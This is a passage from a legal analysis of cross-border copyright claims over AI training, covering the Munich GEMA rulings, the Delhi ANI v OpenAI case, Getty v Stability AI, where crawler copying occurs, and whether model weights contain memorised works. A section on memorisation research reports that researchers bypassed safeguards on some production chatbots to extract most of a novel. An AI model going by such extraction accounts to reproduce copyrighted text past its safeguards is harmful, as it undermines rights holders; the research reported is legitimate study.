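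The Munich judges discussed both rulings and also relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed to a magazine Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court held that the new artistic style did not make this use transformative when the portrait served substantially the same purpose as the photograph. This helps GEMA because a generated track with nearly the same melody could serve the same purpose for someone who wants to hear "Forever Young".

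According to Pinsent Masons, the judges concluded that Suno had gone beyond what fair use can justify. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that fair use did not protect the training because the generator reproduces the works it was trained on.

### Objections to the fair use ruling

TLBlog notes that the court's assessment of fair use is already controversial, although it credits the judges with a solid understanding of US law. One could object that they let the outputs count too heavily against the training. An American judge could find that Suno infringed by generating a near-copy of "Big in Japan" and still excuse the copying done for training, because it also helped the model learn to produce millions of tracks that resemble no particular song. OpenAI makes a similar argument in Delhi, that training and answers are separate acts. But the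 outputs are at least evidence of what the training was for, and Suno's outputs, unlike those in ANI's case, did reproduce the works.

Another objection concerns the evidence. Suno said GEMA had not shown that anybody listened to the generated tracks instead of the originals. It added that GEMA's own people had requested the tracks in the case. GEMA replied that Suno had to prove there was no harm. American law broadly supports GEMA on this, because fair use is a defence that the defendant normally has to prove. However, an American court would usually decide whether there was harm only after the parties had disclosed many documents and questioned witnesses at length. The Munich judges held one hearing on the merits, and the only witness testified about who wrote "Daddy Cool" and who could sign for its late composer.

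If fair use failed because the model reproduces these six hits, the ruling also settles little about the recordings that Suno copied but the model never reproduces.

Since the judgment, American case law has moved somewhat in GEMA's favour. In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a 2025 ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material derived from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the legal points in a court decision. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), the judges agreed that the copying was not fair use. Their opinion binds district courts in the circuit, but it was still under seal on 30 September while the parties proposed redactions.

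The decision makes the Munich result seem less unusual, since an American appeals court has now also refused to excuse copying for AI training. The cases are otherwise quite different, because Ross built a search tool that competed directly with Westlaw, not a model that generates new works. The ruling also does not bind the federal court in Massachusetts, where Universal Music and Sony Music are suing Suno, so that court could find fair use where the Munich court did not. The two disputes concern much of the same training. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno has admitted in the Massachusetts case to training on practically every music file of decent quality that is accessible online.

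### Why this is not the Delhi theory

The Munich court held Suno liable under US law for the training and under German law for what it did in Germany. Its order accordingly forbids training copies "in the territory of the United States" and memorised copies in the territory of Germany. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* could therefore mislead by calling the judgment the first in Europe to hold that training entirely outside the EU "can still cause German copyright liability".

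The Munich judges accepted that Suno's training took place in the United States and judged it under US law. GEMA therefore did not need to show that Suno had fetched anything from a computer in Germany, and Suno could not object that German copyright law does not apply abroad. Justice Bansal, by contrast, applied Indian law and looked for a way to treat storage in the United States as the last step of a process that began in India.

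The Munich approach is also fairer to the defendant in one respect. Under the Delhi theory, OpenAI might have to satisfy Indian fair dealing for copies it made in America, and could face the same demand from any other country whose websites it visited. Suno had to satisfy only American law for its American copies, and could plead the same defence in Munich as in Massachusetts. But copyright owners then have to accept fair use too. If a company trains in a country with a very broad exception, a court that follows Munich will apply that exception.

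### Could other claimants do the same?

Only collecting societies can use section 131. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* confirms that the court based its jurisdiction over the American acts on that section. A record label or newspaper suing Suno in Germany would normally have to rely on section 32, so it could challenge the model and its outputs there but not the training.

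A composer can benefit indirectly by authorising a society to sue. GEMA signed supplementary agreements on AI with the songwriters or their representatives between September 2024 and October 2025. A publisher might also try section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which GEMA relied on as an alternative and which allows claims against a foreign defendant that has assets in Germany. German courts also require a sufficient connection with Germany, so this would probably not help an Indian news agency complaining about copies in America.

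This route works better against American companies than against European ones. According to TLBlog, the EU's regulation on jurisdiction did not apply because Suno is not domiciled in the Union. If it had been, the judges could not have relied on section 131 in the same way. GEMA might have been able to bring a similar training claim against OpenAI's American company, but not against its Irish one.

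Any claimant can avoid these difficulties by suing the company in its home country, where the court's jurisdiction does not depend on where the infringement happened. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted that English courts can hear a claim under US copyright law against a defendant over whom they have jurisdiction. Stability AI is an English company, so when Getty could not prove any training in the UK, it could perhaps have asked the High Court to judge the training under US law, but it sued in the United States instead.

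This approach would appeal to ANI because OpenAI's objection about the reach of the Indian Act would no longer matter. But ANI sued under that Act, and section 62, which lets ANI sue at its head office, appears to cover only rights under the Act. ANI would have to establish jurisdiction over an American-law claim some other way, probably through OpenAI's business in Delhi. India also has no equivalent of the Rome II Regulation to determine which copyright law applies.

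Even if the Delhi court agreed to apply US law, ANI would have a weaker case than GEMA. Justice Bansal provisionally found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and ANI has not accused OpenAI of bypassing technical protection. The dispute would be about American fair use instead of Indian fair dealing, and ANI would lack the facts that counted most against Suno.

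### Remedies and a possible appeal

The Munich judges prohibited all four kinds of infringement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. For the training, they applied American rules on injunctions. Suno had argued that GEMA faced no irreparable harm, that money would be an adequate remedy, and that a German court lacked the facts to apply American principles of equity. It also argued that under US law, claimants can get information only through pre-trial disclosure. The judges nevertheless ordered Suno to report on its copying and revenue and held it liable for damages, which they have not yet calculated. These two orders do not cover "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", for which GEMA sought only an injunction because one of the three co-writers had not signed GEMA's agreement.

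The ban on training in America may be hard to enforce. The judges wrote that a state may enforce its judgments abroad only if the other state agrees. GEMA can pursue any assets Suno has in Germany, but to stop copying on American servers directly, it would probably need an American court. That court might be reluctant to enforce a foreign injunction based on a disputed reading of American law. The orders covering Germany are easier to enforce because they concern a service that Suno provides there from German servers.

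GEMA can enforce each of the four prohibitions provisionally if it deposits €150,000 as security. CMS lists the judgment as not yet final. The Freelance expected Suno to appeal and noted on 7 September that the deadline had not passed. On appeal, Suno could challenge both the ruling on fair use and the use of section 131, since German law allows appeals on the ground that the lower court wrongly assumed international jurisdiction.

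## Where copying takes place when web pages are fetched across a border

GEMA did not have to show where Suno had fetched the songs from, because the Munich court judged the American copies under American law. ANI's training claim may depend on where its works were fetched from. In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), Justice Bansal relied partly on "access of copyrighted works from India" to connect OpenAI's American storage to India. OpenAI replies that the Indian Act does not restrict access.

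### What happens when a crawler requests a page

Suppose that a newspaper in Delhi keeps its website on a server in Mumbai, and that an AI developer runs a crawler on a computer in Virginia. Fetching one article involves six steps:

1. The crawler looks up the website's numerical internet address and opens a connection to it. Most established crawlers also read a file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away.
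2. The crawler sends a short message naming the page it wants. This message contains none of the article.
3. The Mumbai server reads the article from its own disk, assembles the page in memory and splits it into packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. The text of a 600-word article fills about three packets.
4. Routers pass the packets from network to network until they reach Virginia. Each router holds a packet for a tiny fraction of a second, and encryption usually makes the contents unreadable on the way.
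5. The computer in Virginia puts the packets back in order and now has a complete copy of the page in its memory.
6. The crawler's software saves the page to a disk, where it stays until somebody deletes it.

After the page is fetched, the newspaper's original is still on its disk in Mumbai and there is a new, lasting copy in the United States. The only new copy of the whole article in India is the page that the newspaper's own software briefly assembled in the server's memory, as it does for every visitor. If the person requesting a page were responsible for that copy, every reader in Ohio who clicked on an Indian article would be copying it in India. Section 52(1)(b) of the Indian Copyright Act would probably excuse such a copy anyway, because it permits transient storage that is purely part of the technical process of transmission.

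This largely supports OpenAI's argument about access. The process resembles a phone call in which somebody in Mumbai reads an article aloud and somebody in Virginia writes it down. The call takes place in both countries, but the writing happens only in Virginia, and the Act restricts the writing, not the call. This is a problem for Justice Bansal's approach, which in effect treats the whole call as one event, although that is a natural way to describe it.

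Many large websites use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that keeps copies of pages on servers around the world so that they load faster. If somebody in Washington has just read the article, the crawler may receive it from a nearby server in Virginia. Nothing has to leave India at that point, because the article crossed the border earlier, when the network fetched it on the newspaper's behalf.

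### The example under each view

The developer now trains a model in Iowa on the article and runs the model on American servers. A user in Delhi asks about the events in the article, and the model generates an answer worded differently from the article.

Under Justice Bansal's provisional view, the Indian Act may cover the copy stored in Virginia, because the chain of copying began in Mumbai and the developer serves users in Delhi. If it does, the developer would have to rely on fair dealing. Under OpenAI's view, the Act covers only the answer, which does not infringe because it does not repeat the article.

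No court in England has ruled on where copying takes place when a web page is fetched across a border, but Getty accepted that it needed an act of copying in the UK. A newspaper taking the same approach in India could rely only on the momentary copy made on its own server. It could not claim that the model was imported either, because a user in Delhi receives no copy of it.

The reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI* would help the newspaper only if the answer repeated the article, or if the model had memorised the article and the developer had installed the model in India. A court that followed *GEMA v. Suno* could apply American law, including fair use, to the copy in Virginia if it had jurisdiction over that claim.

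The fetch matters only under the Delhi view. The other views would lead to the same result wherever the newspaper hosted its website.

### Three meanings of "accessed from India"

*OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the July finding as resting on the fact that the content "was accessed from India". The phrase could mean that the computer sending the page was in India, that the work came from an Indian publisher, or that the person accessing it was in India. When only some of these are true, the outcome can depend on which meaning a court chooses.

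| Facts | Sending computer in India? | Indian publisher's work? | Person accessing it in India? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newspaper's website is on a server in Singapore | No | Yes | No |
| Developer takes the article from a US dataset | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's employee in India selects the data | Yes | Yes | Partly |

**The website is in Singapore.** The article now travels from Singapore to Virginia, so if the location of the sending computer matters, the copying no longer starts in India. Yet the newspaper's journalists and most of its readers are still in Delhi. It would be odd if the reach of Indian copyright law changed because the newspaper had found a cheaper hosting company. It would be just as odd if a French newspaper could rent a server in Mumbai and claim the protection of Indian law against an American crawler. Justice Bansal worried that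 infringers would move their servers to avoid Indian law, and this test would create a similar problem with publishers.

A court could avoid these results by asking whether the work came from an Indian publisher. But a work's origin does not show where anybody copied it, and the Berne Convention generally requires countries to protect foreign authors as well as their own. This reading also fits the judgment poorly, because Justice Bansal referred to the transmission of the works "abroad", which implies that they started out in India. He therefore seems to have meant the location of the sending computer, despite the odd results.

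A developer may get a newspaper article from a US dataset such as Common Crawl, which fetches pages with its own crawler and keeps its archive on Amazon servers in Virginia. Common Crawl fetched the article from the newspaper's server in Mumbai, and a developer that downloads the archive never contacts that server. The developer is therefore connected to the fetch in Mumbai only through another organisation. Justice Bansal gave no rule for when a defendant is responsible for a step that somebody else took. Holding the developer responsible would be reasonable if it had commissioned the archive, but it is harder to justify when the archive is available to everyone.

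In his account of how language models work, Justice Bansal wrote that developers usually take web text from collections of crawled pages "such as the Common Crawl". If so, many developers may have obtained Indian articles without fetching them from India. But a developer who uses a list of links, such as LAION's, still has to fetch each item from the original website.

If an employee in the developer's Bengaluru office decides which Indian news sites the crawler should visit, that decision is not itself copying. However, section 14 of the Indian Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right "to do or authorise the doing of" the restricted acts, so a newspaper could argue that the employee authorised the copying, and did so in India.

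The weakness of that argument is that the copying still happened in Virginia. An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), a case about the home video release of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*. It held that a company does not infringe American copyright by authorising, from within the United States, acts that take place entirely abroad. Holbrook's *Copyright Extraterritoriality* (2025) also argues that the American authorisation right should cover only infringing acts inside the country. An Indian court could interpret its own statute differently, but it would have to explain how someone can infringe by authorising an act that the statute does not reach.

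The newspaper would have a stronger claim if the employee downloaded a sample of articles to a laptop in Bengaluru to check their quality. That would be electronic storage in India, and the developer would need a defence such as fair dealing. But the claim would cover only the articles in the sample, not everything the crawler stored in Virginia. Similar possibilities, such as the unexplained movement of data to London, helped Getty's training claim proceed in 2023. The July judgment records no allegation that OpenAI's staff selected or stored training data in India.

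This last variation gives the newspaper its strongest claim under Indian law, and the claim would be just as strong if the website were in Singapore.

### Where ANI's website was

The court made no finding on where the computers that served ANI's website were located. ANI has told the press that the site is in India, but no court has tested this. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI反问印度法院* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters' story, describes OpenAI as arguing that accessing and transmitting public content from India does not mean the training took place there. OpenAI thus seems willing to argue the appeal assuming the site is in India, perhaps because its legal argument does not depend on the site's location.

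A trial would require more detail. Until ANI identifies an article that OpenAI used in training, nobody can trace how it reached America. Because ANI's subscribers republish its stories, OpenAI could have obtained copies of the same story from Mumbai, Singapore and an archive in Virginia. Only the Mumbai copy clearly fits the chain that Justice Bansal described.

Technical records might show which country some articles were fetched from. Crawler operators commonly log the time and address of each request, and Common Crawl's archive files record the internet address of the server that supplied each page. That address usually indicates the server's country, but it is much less reliable when a website uses a content delivery network, because the same address can lead to servers in several countries.

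### Canada's real and substantial connection test

An Ontario court has come closest to Justice Bansal's reasoning. In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025 ONSC 6217), the Toronto Star and other newspaper publishers sued OpenAI companies for copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Justice Kimmel dismissed the claims against four of the companies but held that the court could hear the claims against six others.

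One ground was that the publishers had a good arguable case that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario. The judge's examples included scraping content from websites hosted in Canada, sending it out of Ontario and using it to train models. The Delhi case involves much the same chain of acts, but the Canadian publishers' case expressly included the location of the websites.

The ruling concerns jurisdiction, so it settles less than that similarity suggests. OpenAI argued that the court had no power over claims beyond the territorial scope of the Canadian Copyright Act. Justice Kimmel treated the Act's scope as a separate matter and left OpenAI free to raise it later. OpenAI still appealed. Justice Bansal, by contrast, gave a provisional view on the reach of India's Copyright Act.

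Justice Kimmel relied on *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about royalties for music on the internet. The Court held that Canadian copyright law can apply to an online communication that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The factors include the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user, and their weight varies from case to case. The connection can exist whether the communication is sent from Canada or received there.

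If an Indian court applied these factors to the fetch, the newspaper would have a respectable argument, since the publisher and its server are both in India. Moving the website to a server in Singapore would weaken the connection to India but not necessarily end it. Weighing several factors seems more sensible than relying only on the location of one computer, though it would make the result harder to predict.

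But the 2004 decision was about communicating works to the public, not copying them. In *Sirius Canada v. CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010) and *Maier Estate v. Bulger* (2024), Canada's federal courts declined to apply its test to the reproduction right. They held that the only relevant factor for copying is where the copy is fixed in material form. Justice Kimmel did not refer to either case. On their approach, the developer makes its stored copy in Virginia, so domestic law does not cover it, even if the article is Indian. The test would still help with an answer that communicated the article to a user in Delhi.

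The Canadian publishers also have a contract claim, which depends less on where the copying happened. They say OpenAI broke their websites' terms of use by scraping the sites for commercial purposes, and Justice Kimmel found that they had a good arguable case. OpenAI can still dispute whether a crawler's visit creates a contract. ANI's two claims in the Delhi suit are both for copyright infringement, so it has no contract claim to fall back on there.

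### The EU's targeting test

*Football Dataco v. Sportradar*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2012, concerned live statistics from English and Scottish football matches. Football Dataco accused Sportradar, a German company, of copying data from its database and supplying it to betting websites that British customers used. Sportradar argued that it used the data only in Germany and Austria, where its servers were.

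The Court disagreed and held that sending data to a user's computer in another member state takes place at least in the user's country if the evidence shows that the sender intended to target people there. It was not enough that people there could reach the website. Relevant evidence included the data's coverage of English matches, the use of English, and Sportradar's contracts with betting companies serving British customers.

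The Court was also concerned about evasion. If only the server's location counted, a company could target the public in one country and escape its law by keeping the server in another. The Court was discussing material that the defendant sent into the country, and users in Britain received the disputed data in *Football Dataco*. Justice Bansal's argument sounds similar, but nobody in India receives the articles stored in Virginia.

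In the example, the targeting test would place the model's answer in India, because the developer sells its service there. The test would help little in locating the fetch, because there the newspaper is the sender and the developer is the recipient. The result would depend on whether the newspaper had targeted readers in America, and at most the test would place the newspaper's own transmission partly in the United States.

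The case also concerned the EU's special database right, which has no equivalent in India, rather than copyright. The database right separately covers "extraction", which means transferring a substantial part of a database to another medium. Justice Bansal's emphasis on access fits a right against taking material out of a database better than it fits a right against copying. However, the Court based its answer on Sportradar's act of sending the data, so it did not decide where extraction takes place.

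### The US predicate-act doctrine

American courts have sometimes let copyright owners recover an infringer's foreign profits. The owner must first prove a complete infringement inside the United States, known as the predicate act, and then show that the profits resulted from it.

*Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* (1998) concerned a news agency's footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which the defendants copied in New York without permission and transmitted to broadcasters abroad. A federal appeals court held that the copying in New York was a complete infringement, so the agency could also seek the profits from the foreign use. In a 2003 appeal, the court limited this to the defendants' profits and excluded the agency's own losses overseas.

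The doctrine would be most useful to the Delhi newspaper if it sued in America. The copy in Virginia is a domestic act under American law, so the newspaper would not need to prove anything about the fetch. If fair use did not excuse the copy, the newspaper could argue that some of the developer's revenue from Indian subscribers resulted from the infringement. But it would be very difficult to work out how much one article contributed to a model trained on billions of pages.

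The doctrine would not support the Delhi court's reasoning. American courts start with an infringement at home and follow its proceeds abroad, whereas Justice Bansal started with access in India, which he did not find to be an infringement, and reasoned from it to a restricted act abroad. An Indian version of the doctrine would therefore need a predicate act in India, such as the sample of articles on the Bengaluru laptop. Even then, it would give the newspaper a claim to some foreign profits but would not bring the copying in Virginia under Indian law.

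Holbrook doubts that the predicate-act doctrine should survive even in the United States. Courts developed it before the Supreme Court set out a two-step method for deciding how far federal statutes reach, in a line of cases culminating in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress intended the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the conduct on which the statute focuses and asks whether that conduct happened in the United States. Holbrook argues that lower courts have applied this method inconsistently in copyright cases and should at least reconsider the doctrine.

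An Indian court using the same method would probably place the newspaper's training claim outside the Act. Section 1(2) limits the Act to India, and the reproduction right focuses on making copies, which the developer did in Virginia. The answer delivered in Delhi could still count as domestic. In *Spanski Enterprises v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), a US federal appeals court used this method to hold a Polish broadcaster liable for streaming programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States.

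## Whether a trained model contains the works it was trained on

How an article reached a foreign server matters less if the trained model contains the article, because the model's weights are then also a copy. The copyright owner can sue over that copy in the country where the company keeps or supplies it, without proving where the training took place. The courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether the models before them contained copies. Most of the difference comes from what the parties conceded and tested, but some of it is legal.

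### The evidence in London, Munich and Delhi

Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs, so nobody tested whether they did. The judgment, available from The National Archives, records general evidence from an expert witness, Professor Brox, who explained that the model learns statistical patterns associated with concepts and could not possibly store all its training images. The largest LAION dataset has 5.85 billion entries and takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit into 3.44 gigabytes, which is little more than half a byte per image in that dataset.

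This calculation shows that the model cannot contain all the works it was trained on, but it could still contain some of them. If the weights held nothing else, they would have room for about 90,000 images of the dataset's average file size. According to a technical primer agreed for the trial, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images, mainly because of duplicates in the training data. But there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works, and the judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that another copyright owner may have a stronger incentive than Getty to pursue a claim over outputs.

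In Munich, OpenAI admitted that all nine song lyrics were in its training data, and GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search before asking the model for them, so the judges could compare the lyrics with its answers. LG München I explained that simple prompts are a way of proving memorisation, not a condition for it. If the training data is unknown, researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to a text, which tends to be very high for text it has memorised.

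The judges may have gone slightly further than this evidence allowed. They defined memorisation as the complete adoption of training data in the weights and found that the model had taken in the lyrics completely, but ChatGPT reproduced only some passages of four of the songs correctly. The finding is better supported for the passages that GEMA recovered. That may be enough, since the order covers copying the lyrics "in whole or in part".

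ANI's evidence concerned the same two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not have proved memorisation. According to Mondaq, all 14 articles ANI relied on appeared after the models' training cut-offs, which the Indian law firm BananaIP gives as April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. Justice Bansal therefore thought ChatGPT's answers more likely came from live web search.

The dates settle the question for those 14 articles, but not for anything ANI published before the cut-offs. The judge accepted that models can memorise text word for word and that reproducing it would infringe copyright. Intepat therefore says the output claim failed "on the evidence, not as a rule".

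| Case | Model | Evidence about the works | Finding about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs | No copies |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Lyrics in the training data; recovered without web search | Copies of nine lyrics |
| GEMA v. Suno | Suno's music models | Songs in the training data; recognisable in generated tracks | Copies of six songs |
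| ANI v. OpenAI | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Articles published after the training cut-offs | Memorisation not shown; left for trial |

All four findings of fact could be correct. For example, GPT-4 could contain the lyrics of "Männer" but no ANI articles. The courts in the Suno and Getty cases had different evidence, although The Freelance writes that the Suno ruling "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. The Munich judges had heard recognisable versions of the songs, while the London judge had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's photographs.

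### How much text researchers have recovered

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, studied models whose weights anyone can download, which let them calculate how likely a model was to produce a particular text. They divided books into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was more than 50%.

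To pass this test, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%, because 0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly one half. A good knowledge of English would rarely be enough to reach that level.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for about 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure for Llama 1 65B, an older Meta model of similar size, was 4.4%. Llama 3.1 70B passed for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

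The 42% figure for Llama 3.1 70B is the share of the Harry Potter book that passed one particular test, not the share the model contains. In a later version of the study, the researchers got the model to generate nearly the whole book from the first line of chapter one. A court using a different test could get a much higher or lower figure.

Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders see only their answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, measured how much of a book four such models would reproduce in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. These were their results for the same Harry Potter book:

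| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than its memory, and does not show that its weights contain little of the book. The safeguards matter to a claim about the model's answers, because they affect what users receive, but much less to a claim about its weights, which are the same whether or not the model refuses.

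Companies have since replaced all these models, and neither study tested news articles or the two OpenAI models in the Munich and Delhi cases. Still, the studies found that some models can reproduce nearly all of a famous novel, but far less of most books. These results refute both the developers' claim that weights never retain protected text and the copyright owners' claim that every model is an archive of its training data.

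### The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

OpenAI described its model's weights as patterns learned from the whole training set. The Munich judges thought this made no legal difference as long as the lyrics were in the model in a reproducible form, so they did not need to reject the description. They compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files.

To make an MP3, software analyses a recording, discards the parts that listeners are unlikely to notice, and stores the rest as numbers. A device must decode the file before anyone can hear the recording, but EU law still treats the file as a copy.

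The MP3 comparison supports the judges' view that a copy can lose detail, but training a model differs from MP3 encoding in other ways. An MP3 encoder processes one recording so that a player can restore it, and this works for practically any song. Training processes a huge number of works to make a model that can write new text, and most of those works cannot be recovered from the model. It may therefore be fair to call a model a compressed copy of "Männer", but not of everything in its training data.

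Writing about the Getty case on TechnoLlama, Andres Guadamuz similarly argues that even if a model is a form of lossy compression, it does not store all its training data, so a copyright owner has to show that it memorised a particular work. He also argues that copyright does not restrict memorisation itself, since otherwise a person could be sued for learning a poem by heart. That comparison is less convincing, because companies save model weights to servers in Germany and offer them for download, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

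German scholars disagree about the Munich court's reasoning. Förster cites Franz Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Alexander Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Models do differ from MP3 files in this way. All the data in an MP3 file describes one recording, while the weights that help a model reproduce "Männer" also help it write recipes and computer code.

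However, this does not explain where the lyrics came from. GEMA's prompts did not supply them and web search was off, so they must have come from the model. This argument weakens as the prompt supplies more of the work, so OpenAI's riddle of thirteen tasks proved little.

OpenAI objected that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when somebody enters a prompt. GEMA replied that the weights no longer change once training is finished, so the same input always produces the same probabilities. ChatGPT's answers vary because a later step chooses among the likely tokens, and OpenAI could switch that variation off. An MP3 file also makes no sound until somebody plays it, but it still contains a copy of the recording. If a lyric reliably comes out in response to its title, the Munich court seems right that the model contains a copy.

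The parties in the London case argued over several comparisons of this kind, but the judge found them unhelpful and set them all aside as controversial. Lawyers continue to suggest new ones. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) compares training works to the ingredients of a cake, which nobody can recover after baking. This comparison fits most works in a training set, but not the lyrics that GEMA recovered.

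### Where the legal tests conflict

The London judge might not have ruled for GEMA on the Munich evidence. In her view, an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and copying can include electronic storage "in any medium". GEMA could argue that GPT-4's weights store the lyrics in this way. OpenAI could reply that the judge contrasted storing works with learning patterns from them.

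The two courts' reasoning conflicts most clearly on this question. The London judge treated learning patterns as an alternative to storing a work, whereas the Munich judges thought a model could store a work by learning its patterns thoroughly enough. According to the primer agreed for the London trial, a network can learn patterns and store a work at the same time, which supports the Munich view. If a model recited complete lyrics, an English court would probably find that it contained a copy, but no English court has had to decide this.

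Getty's appeal will not settle this question either because, as Carpmaels & Ransford note, Getty did not dispute at trial that the weights contained no copies, so the Court of Appeal will not consider the point. If Getty wins its argument about how the model was made, a copyright owner could sue in the UK over a downloaded model without proving memorisation, which would make UK law stricter than the Munich rulings in that respect.

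Indian law is even less settled, because ANI's evidence did not require Justice Bansal to decide whether a model's weights are a copy of a text the model never reproduces. That question could determine whether ANI has a claim over a model stored in India when filters stop ChatGPT from reproducing its articles. If only ChatGPT's answers can infringe, where the weights are stored matters much less.

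The courts also differ over how easily a work must be retrievable for a model to contain a copy of it. The Munich judges said a copy can exist even if the work is difficult to make perceptible, and they cited academic support for this even where retrieving the work would require full access to the model's parameters. They also acknowledged a contrary view in a German commentary. They did not need this point to decide the case, because GEMA had retrieved the works with simple prompts. If other courts adopt the Munich judges' view, a developer could be treated as having a copy on its servers even if no ordinary user can retrieve it.

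According to SpicyIP, Justice Bansal distinguished the Munich case partly because ANI had used detailed, repeated prompts, which he called adversarial. In one of them, ANI asked ChatGPT to "try to tell me exactly what she said". SpicyIP doubts that the word "exactly" makes a prompt adversarial, since the term usually refers to attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

The objection is a good one, especially for a claim about the weights. Asking for an article's exact words does not supply any of them, so if a model without web search responds by repeating the article, that is evidence that the model memorised it. Even a prompt that bypasses safeguards can reveal what is in the weights. How hard the user had to work is more relevant to whether the user or the developer is responsible for the answer.

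None of the courts has said how often a model must reproduce a work before its weights count as a copy. The researchers who studied Llama chose a threshold of 50%, but copyright law has none. A close match in one of 176 attempts, as in the Suno case, can still be strong evidence if the tune is long and distinctive, because such a match is unlikely to occur by chance. A match on a short phrase that many songwriters might use would be much weaker evidence.

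### Why each work and each model needs its own evidence

The Munich ruling against OpenAI covers only nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. GEMA represents a vast number of other songs, and a court can infer little from the result for "Atemlos" about a song that appears on one obscure website. Within the same model, the extent of memorization differed more than three-hundredfold between the Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*.

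This makes it difficult to bring one claim for a whole catalogue. A claimant could test a sample, but the defendant may dispute what it shows about the rest. Stability AI rejected any suggestion that the court could extrapolate from Getty's sample works, although that dispute was not about memorisation. A sample of a publisher's best-known books would almost certainly exaggerate how much of its catalogue a model had memorised. A random sample would be fairer, but might turn up few memorised books.

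A finding about one model may also be out of date by the time a court makes it. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 through ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, more than six months before the Munich ruling, and introduced GPT-5 that August. A change in training data or method can change what a model memorises, and newer models do not necessarily memorise less. Llama 3.1 70B retained far more of the Harry Potter book than Llama 1 65B. GEMA would have to test GPT-5 before claiming that its weights contain the same nine lyrics.

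ANI could improve its evidence before trial by testing the models, without web search, on articles published before their cut-offs, which are April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. The most promising articles would be those that many of its subscribers republished. ANI could also run the same tests on articles published after the cut-offs, which the models cannot have memorised. If the models' outputs matched the older articles no more closely than the newer ones, the similarities would probably come from standard news phrasing or from the prompts.

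If ANI recovered long passages this way, it could show that OpenAI had trained on those articles, but not where OpenAI had obtained them. The result would therefore do little to support Justice Bansal's theory that the copying began in India.

Memorisation could still weaken OpenAI's defence. According to Guadamuz's analysis of the Delhi ruling on TechnoLlama, the judge considered OpenAI's use of the articles limited to training because ANI had no evidence of memorisation or reproduction. Whether the use was limited to training was one of the three questions the judge asked in deciding if it was fair. Evidence that a model had memorised even a few ANI articles would give the trial court a reason to reconsider fair dealing for those articles, wherever OpenAI keeps the weights.

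## Whether the place of training should decide which copyright law applies

When a model has not memorised a work, the copyright owner's rights depend heavily on where the developer collected its data and trained the model. Copyright owners think this lets developers easily avoid liability by choosing where to do both, while developers think a rule that disregarded location would put them under every country's law at once.

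### The case against letting location decide

Rättzén calls it a loophole when a developer copies works in a country that allows it, finishes the model there, and then sells access in countries where the same copying would infringe copyright. Owners could still sue over answers that repeat their works, so he goes too far in arguing that copyright would become "worthless" if developers could do this freely. But owners would find it hard to sell licences for training. If training abroad costs a developer an extra $2 million, it has little reason to pay more than that for all the licences it would need at home.

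Applying the law of the place of training also hurts authors when the developer isn't trying to avoid another country's law. The Delhi judge was worried about evasion, but if OpenAI is right that Indian copyright law doesn't cover training abroad, ANI can bring a claim over training only under American law, whatever OpenAI's reasons for training there. A large news agency might manage to bring that claim, but a freelance journalist in Delhi could not.

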